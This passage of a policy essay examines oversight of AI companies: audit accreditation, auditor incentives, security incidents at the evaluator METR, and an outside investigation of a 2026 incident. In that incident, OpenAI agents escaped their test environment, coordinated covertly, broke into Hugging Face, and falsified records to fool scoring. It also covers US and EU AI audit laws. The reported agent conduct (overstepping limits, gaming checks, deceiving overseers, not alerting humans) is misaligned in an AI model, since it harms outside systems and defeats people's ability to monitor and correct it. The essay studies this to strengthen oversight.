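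The law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether auditors have improved or their inspector has become more lenient. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the drafts and that Congress investigate. Either could then compare the inspectors' original findings with the published ones.

### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of how good the audits are. AI companies would then help fund research on their own auditors, so the researchers would need protection from the same financial dependence that fees create for auditors.

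The PCAOB's recent history shows a risk in this proposal. A government that approves the body's standards can also weaken them. It would help to give board members fixed terms, fund the body through a compulsory levy, and require it to give Congress the draft findings along with the final report.

The new body also could not copy the PCAOB's sampling, because there are too few AI companies. The PCAOB can review 64 audits at one firm, whereas an AI auditor might complete three or four in a year. The new body could review all of them, but that would be too few to yield reliable deficiency rates. It could get more evidence by planting faults in a test model, giving that model to every auditor, and comparing what they found.

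### Can an audit be an empty ritual?

Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* that audits often become rituals that produce comfort instead of knowledge. Because it is hard to observe whether a hospital gives good care or a bank lends wisely, auditors tend to check whether the organisation has procedures for monitoring itself and whether its paperwork is in order. The organisation then learns to produce good paperwork. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, people usually demand more audits. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that AI audits will turn into "a checkbox exercise".

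An audit can be a ritual without being a fraud, since everyone involved may believe in it. Checking whether an institution followed its procedures is useful when those procedures prevent harm. But people who accept concentrated power because it is audited need evidence that the audit can uncover abuse, and the audit report alone cannot provide it.

Planting violations and counting how many the auditor finds is a direct test, as are back-checks like those in Gujarat. An auditor who misses most of the planted violations offers reassurance without effective scrutiny, even if the report is long. Over a longer period, researchers can compare clean reports with later events. If companies with clean reports turn out to have hidden scandals as often as companies with critical ones, the reports contain little information. Researchers can also measure conduct independently of the auditor, as Olken's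 engineers did when they dug up the roads.

The number of faults an auditor reports is a poor measure of its quality, because trivial faults, like the missing receipts in Olken's villages, are easy to find. The PCAOB's deficiency rate is more informative, since an audit opinion given without enough evidence may well be wrong. Researchers could test this measure by checking whether companies with deficient audits later correct their accounts more often than others. They would need many years of data, because there was only one correction among 312 audits in 2025.

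### Overseers with secrets to lose

An overseer with deep access to an AI company also becomes a target for thieves. METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, holds some companies' confidential information about model design, training and internal incidents. It also has credentials for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year.

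In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app on the server silently disabled the login, and an attacker persuaded one of the agents to reveal a key to publicly available AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use AI models heavily and because the models' developer had donated the credits. The researcher had no access to sensitive information.

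In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through a website for viewing test transcripts. The database contained some sensitive data that METR had included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered the flaw or taken any sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

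METR disclosed these failures itself, which is some evidence of honesty. But before publication it showed the account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their comments. The companies had a legitimate interest in an incident that might have exposed their data. Still, readers who rely on METR to assess those companies would benefit from seeing what changed.

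Outside testing can also cause harm without any theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside evaluator had set up its test environment incorrectly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a similar break-in by one of its models on an error by the testing company Irregular. The developers had an incentive to stress the evaluators' part in these incidents, but an evaluator that tests dangerous abilities needs strong safety controls.

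### When does a second overseer help?

Two overseers, like two AI monitors, catch more abuses than one does if their weaknesses are unrelated. If each misses 30 percent of abuses, together they miss only 9 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and each then misses 60 percent, together they miss 36 percent, which is more than the 30 percent a single careful overseer would miss.

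Overseers also fail together when they rely on the same evidence. Credit-rating agencies used Enron's audited accounts and rated its debt a safe investment until four days before the company went bankrupt. The audit and the rating both depended on figures that Enron had falsified, though to a lender they looked like two separate checks. Two auditors of an AI company would have the same weakness if both accepted the company's list of its models. Instead, one could start from records of computer use and the other could interview staff.

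A second overseer can also make bribery more expensive. In the earlier example, silence was worth 50 to the power holder, half of a bribe's value reached the auditor, and without back-checks it took a reward of 25 to get an honest report. Suppose instead that two auditors find the evidence separately, and the reward goes to whichever reports it first. The power holder must bribe both but will not pay more than 50 in total. If it offers each auditor 25, the bribe is worth only 12.5 to each, so any reward above 12.5 gives them a reason to report. Competition authorities use a similar method when they grant immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

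This advantage disappears if both auditors must agree before anyone acts, because the power holder then needs to bribe only one of them. Strulovici notes that using several auditors may make collusion harder but raises the problem of how they decide jointly. Suppose again that each auditor misses 30 percent of abuses and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent power holders. If either can trigger a halt, they miss 9 percent of abuses but halt almost 10 percent of innocent power holders. If both must agree, they halt only 0.25 percent of innocent power holders but miss 51 percent of abuses.

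Each extra overseer also adds a risk that secrets will leak. If each has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak among five overseers is almost 10 percent. But they do not all need the same access. One team could examine the model's weights on the company's premises while another checks the financial records, with neither keeping copies. Either team could be able to order a short pause, and a court could decide whether to extend it.

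## What did an outside investigation of OpenAI show in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on the ExploitGym tasks to measure how well its models could break into software. The research environment was meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They entered its production systems between 11 and 13 July and copied private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this publicly the next day.

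OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and what happened can be compared with the five requirements for oversight. The case is an easier test of oversight than a suspected abuse of power would be, because OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack anyone and also wanted to know why they had.

### The terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They had planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits, the last of which ended on 16 August.

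OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

METR had already proposed questions like the first six for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

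METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. They could not keep the credits as personal income, so the credits gave them little personal reason to please the company. But OpenAI supplied the computing power for an investigation of its own systems and set the limit on how fast the investigators could use it. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold between their first and last visits.

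### Getting the rest of the evidence

The investigators began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the full message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. They offered OpenAI a choice between assembling a fuller set of records and publishing sooner with the gaps described, and OpenAI chose to publish sooner.

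The investigators then tested how much was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

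OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. If agents missing from these transcripts had written 5 percent or more of the messages, a sample with at most one untraced message would have occurred less than 4 percent of the time.

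On this last visit, the investigators also discovered that some agents had falsified the record of the commands they ran, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scoring of the agents' tests. If the investigation had ended a week earlier, its report would have missed them.

Like the declared sites in Iraq, OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, and incomplete records can mislead people even when they are accurate. The investigators could measure the gap because they could compare the transcripts with a separate record, the message board. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming the gap and then filling most of it.

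The investigators still depended on OpenAI in other ways. They could not search its systems themselves. They also could not query the unreleased research model that powered about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI assured them that it had shown them every critical step from that period. OpenAI's switch to a fresh copy of the software that hosted the messages erased the earlier board, but OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage. An investigator with the power to demand records could have checked the contents of that storage.

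### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. It reconstructs the break-in in technical detail and explains that the agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions.

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours these agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring system would notice. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI had not in fact switched on the check they feared.

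The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. Restricting access to the answers would stop an agent that is trying to steal them, but not one that already has them and is trying to deceive the examiner.

The investigators also showed that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

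In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outsiders' report far more revealing. Its findings were embarrassing to OpenAI and some were new, which is good evidence that the company did not turn the investigation into publicity for itself.

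### What they could not examine

Some of the most important facts about OpenAI's conduct come only from OpenAI. Its agents began leaving one another messages in May, during training. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity brought down the system they were using, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

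OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It deserves credit for publishing this. But readers have only OpenAI's own account of why the tests continued, because the investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not a public investigator.

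The end date of 13 July excluded another serious event on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had a reason to stop at 13 July, because Hugging Face cut the attackers off that day, but some of the later agents built on what the earlier ones had left behind. Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the later agents seem to have completed a project at which the earlier ones had failed. She learned this from OpenAI's report, which the investigators had not seen before publication.

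The outside investigators examined the agents' conduct thoroughly but hardly examined the company's. Their findings may be enough for a researcher who wants to understand AI agents, but someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI with a great deal of power also needs to know how its managers respond to an alarm when stopping would delay their work.

### Analysts that believed the suspects

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the attackers. Perrigo (2026) pointed out this paradox in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, and the investigators warned that it could weaken their work.

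The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow. They also made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the model also often took an agent's account of events at face value when it read that agent's transcript. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI analyst failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

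The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They spot-checked what they could and did not have time to read all the results of some searches. Their counts of messages and participants are probably sound, because they checked several of the counts in more than one way. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less certain, because it depends on a model that tended to excuse the agents it was reading about.

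Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis would have helped, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights could have avoided this problem by running on OpenAI's own computers. The investigators could also have hidden invented transcripts with known deceptions among the real ones and counted how many of those deceptions the analysts caught.

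### "Judgment calls"

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It commented on drafts four times, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than a hundred. They paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model.

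According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text marks as removed. This is a useful safeguard because the investigators had seen the missing material and could judge whether it mattered, but it does not let readers check that judgment.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admit that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

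Their concern is reasonable even for investigators who care only about informing the public. Suppose ten serious incidents occur in the next few years, and companies invite investigators to examine four if they always write bluntly, but seven if they soften their reports. If each softened report contains 80 percent as much information as a blunt one, the public learns more from the softened reports (7 × 0.8 = 5.6, compared with 4). But if softening removes 60 percent of the information instead of 20, the public learns less (7 × 0.4 = 2.8). Readers of a softened report do not know which case is closer to the truth.

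The admission is evidence that the investigators were honest, since nobody would have known about the problem otherwise, but also that they depended on OpenAI. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone, because the investigators could work out for themselves what they might lose by writing a harsh report. Standing by their conclusions does not fully solve the problem, because readers of a long technical report rely on the investigators to decide what goes in the summary and how serious it sounds, and such a concern can affect those choices.

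### A strong precedent?

METR thinks the exercise set a "strong precedent" for investigating cases in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. There is a good case for this. OpenAI let outsiders in nine days after it discovered its part in the attack, while its own staff were still working out what had happened. It gave them unredacted transcripts and let them speak to nine researchers in some depth. It invited them back twice when the evidence was incomplete.

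The terms were also better than those METR had accepted before. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Not all later agreements were as good. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. They had started work before Anthropic announced closer cooperation with evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had terms similar to those of the OpenAI investigation. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

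In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. His point about authority applies equally to OpenAI, which could have ended the investigation after the first visit.

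Gyges's objections show that the next company can offer investigators worse terms, or none. If OpenAI's agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of it, because there would have been no outside victim to announce a break-in. The objections don't show that the findings are wrong, and a report that shocked its readers is hard to describe as captured.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different worry about relying on evaluators. It argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to audit companies' claims against settled standards. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot help develop such standards. The Hugging Face report did fairly well by this measure, because it explained its methods, published some of the agents' own words and listed its weaknesses at length.

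### What a legal mandate would have changed

| Requirement | How the case scores | What a law could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak: no fee, but OpenAI controlled the invitation, dates and redactions | An investigator that OpenAI did not choose, with power to set its own scope |
| Access | Good for the attack itself; poor for OpenAI's decisions | A right to records from May to late July, and to interview managers |
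| Competence | Skilled people, but too few, with unreliable AI analysts | Time, staff and money for a separate analysis |
| Honest reporting | Good: clear about gaps, redactions and pressure | A regulator that sees the full text and rules on disputed redactions |
| Consequences | Weak: no power to order anything | A duty on OpenAI to answer the findings, and a body able to halt its tests |

The score for consequences is low, although OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It did both before the investigators arrived, so their work cannot have caused either. Platformer reports that the investigators' findings, and Cotra's account of them, renewed the debate about whether lawmakers should prepare ways to slow AI development. The debate could matter more than any recommendation to OpenAI, but any response depends on politicians, who may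 lose interest.

A legal mandate would have done the most to make the investigators independent. If they had a right to enter after every serious incident, they could not lose the next invitation by writing a harsh report, so they would have no reason to soften it. In the example above, they could investigate all ten incidents and report bluntly on each. A law could also have required OpenAI to preserve its records and to report the earlier incidents in May and June, perhaps in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

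The law could not have increased the number of people able to understand the transcripts, and a public investigator might have taken longer than nine days to arrive. A public investigator would also have had to answer to somebody, and a government that relies on OpenAI's models could interfere with the investigation, as the company might. GovAI recommends that outside assessments of AI companies cover how they monitor their own agents and what those agents have permission to do, with clear ways to escalate serious concerns. This investigation did not cover OpenAI's monitoring of its agents or their permissions.

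Staff who are compelled to answer might also be less forthcoming than the researchers who answered the investigators' questions voluntarily. The staff who decided on 27 June to let the run continue can best explain why, so they would need protection like that given to pilots who report safety problems.

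## What would current AI laws and bills require of auditors?

No US law required OpenAI to give METR's investigators access. A few laws provide for outsiders to examine AI companies, and bills before the US Congress would give auditors more access and let the government stop a dangerous model.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three US state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026.

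Only proposals exist at the federal level. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its backers have since revised it, but the table follows the July text.

| Instrument | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What becomes public | Who can stop a model |
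|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission, which may appoint outside experts | The model, including source code, and the developer's documents | Little, because confidentiality rules protect what the Commission obtains | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | Enough of the model to test it for serious risks | A summary, if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks | Nobody, under the Code alone |
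| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No compulsory audit | Not applicable | The developer's safety framework and its reports on new models | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted 2026) | The developer, every year | Whatever the law's access rules cover | Audit results, under the law's publication rules | Nobody, on the audit alone |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill) | The developer | All records, systems and staff reasonably necessary | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The Secretary of Commerce |
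| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment of the largest developers (bill) | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The same, without redactions | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The Secretary of Commerce |

### Laws that already exist

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do so. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or send independent experts, and the developer has no say in who examines the model. The Commission can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

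The Code of Practice gives companies more discretion. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, but they pick the evaluators. They may skip outside testing if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. There are few specialists, so the second exception could apply quite often.

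The AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this month because their agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a finished product but not the testing during which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

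California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn the authorities of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires companies to give auditors access. Whistleblower protection partly makes up for this, since a company cannot choose which employees will speak up.

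Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, while California has begun to regulate the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bans anyone who is not on it from offering AI audits. California will soon have this register, but SB 53 does not require anyone to hire an AI auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The coalition advised lawmakers on some of these measures, so it has a stake in presenting them as a foundation.

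### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee could not depend on the result. This audit would not test whether the framework is any good, so a company with a weak one could still pass easily.

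The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only their own staff use. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a crime committed by an unsupervised AI, or an AI that evades control.

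This standard gives the verifier wide discretion. For example, a model that brings $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. One verifier may estimate 1 percent and another 3 percent, and no existing method could settle which is right. Bazerman and his colleagues found that auditors' judgment drifts towards the client's interest in such cases, and here the client hires the verifier.

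In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties non-profit, says it thinks outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But good assessment depends on tests that measure what the assessors want to know, foresight about how people will use or misuse a model, and some agreement about which risks matter most. The centre finds all three hard to achieve at present, and adds that the rules on assessment also need careful design.

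The FRONTIER Act deals with the lack of settled tests by letting each verifier propose its own. An applicant for a licence would have to satisfy a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, that its methods are adequate. Methods could then improve quickly, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence once technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. But a developer could also compare the approved verifiers and hire the one with the easiest tests.

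Several other provisions address problems that arose in the OpenAI investigation. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for softer wording first. If new information made an earlier finding wrong, the verifier would have seven days to report that. If a company blacked out too much of the public version, a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could ask the Under Secretary to read the full text and rule on the redaction within 30 days.

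The Under Secretary could also order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill sets no minimum number, so an official could order none without breaking any rule.

### What a verifier risks by being lenient

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the regulations could not be sued at all.

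Some immunity is reasonable because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm, so few would take the work without protection. But with immunity, a verifier's main risk is losing its licence. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each worth $50 million in profit over ten years, and a critical report gives it a 50 percent chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs it $25 million on average. Losing the licence would cost $150 million, so honesty is more profitable only if a false report has more than a one in six chance of leading to revocation. Catastrophes are too rare to make revocation that likely. Frequent repeat assessments could do so, if the Under Secretary ordered them and acted on the results.

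The bill also sets no limit on how long a developer may keep the same verifier. A company that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but even the smallest company in the top group takes in more than $4.5 million a day, so the penalty alone might not make it open its records. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which is much harder to treat as a business cost.

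Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Once developers can build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### Overriding the states

The July text would also have stopped states from setting their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, had a similar clause that would have lapsed after three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported on 4 December.

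Companies complain, with some justification, that following several sets of rules means more paperwork, but state audits give some protection if a federal regulator stops doing its job. A president who wanted to spare a favoured company could tell the Commerce Department to approve lenient verifiers, but would have no such control over Illinois.

### Proposals that rely more on government

Two other federal proposals would take more of the decision away from the developer. Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would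 start only after 18 months.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft under negotiation in the Senate. It would have allowed the government to block models, imposed a legal duty of care on developers, and overridden state laws.

California's proposed Assure Act, from December, would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). A law of this kind could make arrangements like Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI permanent and mandatory.

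The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private assessors are needed. It comments on a regulatory blueprint that OpenAI published in June, which assumed that a new industry of private assessors would develop. The paper suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading American developers. It adds that a federal check before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

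Government assessors would be more independent of the companies than private verifiers, but they would depend on the politicians who appoint them. After *Slaughter*, Congress would struggle to protect the head of a federal agency from dismissal by the president if the agency could block models as well as assess them. Private verifiers are harder for a president to dismiss, although the FRONTIER Act's licences would give the Commerce Department power over them too.

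### Why AI companies are asking for audits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws had been right while the risks were unclear, but that AI now needs rules like those for aircraft. Models above a size threshold would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency, or private organisations inspected by the government, would run the tests. The government could then block a model, but only because of one of these dangers, and there would be safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

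In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training as well as release. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had backed state laws before, but never a federal duty to submit to outside assessment. OpenAI supports only parts of the bill.

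Critics suspect a commercial motive. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, and large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to the November plan by speaking of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the biggest companies. Rules can do this even when every auditor is honest.

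The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. If continuing verification cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 percent of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million, but 0.1 percent for a company that spends $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act would not require the start-up to have a verifier, or even a yearly audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, says it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A small company that trained a model above the size threshold would still have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, which is fairly cheap.

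So this bill would probably not keep start-ups out of the market, but it could benefit large companies in other ways. They employ most of the people who understand the technology, so they will strongly influence what counts as adequate. They would also choose their own verifiers. The July text would have replaced three state rules with one federal rule, which is worth a lot to a company that operates everywhere. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check these details. Critics who consider only the company's motive may end up opposing audits that would restrain the companies they distrust.

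Amodei's proposed wait between models fits the critics' theory less well, because it would mainly delay whoever is ahead and give everyone else time to catch up. A leading company might still welcome the wait if its managers feared the race more than they feared their rivals.

### Who audits the government?

A government that can block AI models is itself a power holder. A June 2026 executive order created what it called a voluntary framework for companies to give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

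Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the administration's framework amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The government may have had good reasons to act against Anthropic's models. Amodei had written that month that models of this class posed real dangers to cybersecurity. But nobody outside the government can compare the decision with a published standard, or tell whether a company on better terms with the White House would have been treated the same way. Anyone who would not trust an AI company on such evidence has no better reason to trust the Commerce Department.

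The FRONTIER Act would put limits on such orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the company must do to have it lifted. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

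A provisional order could also have kept Anthropic's models off the market for the 19 days they were unavailable, but it would have come with a written reason and somebody to appeal to. Export control law offers much less protection, because a 2018 statute exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies.

One way around these limits is to restrict a model on other grounds. The bill makes its emergency orders the only means by which federal officials may restrict a model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", in the words of Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An official who cited foreign policy or ordinary national security instead could probably still use export controls.

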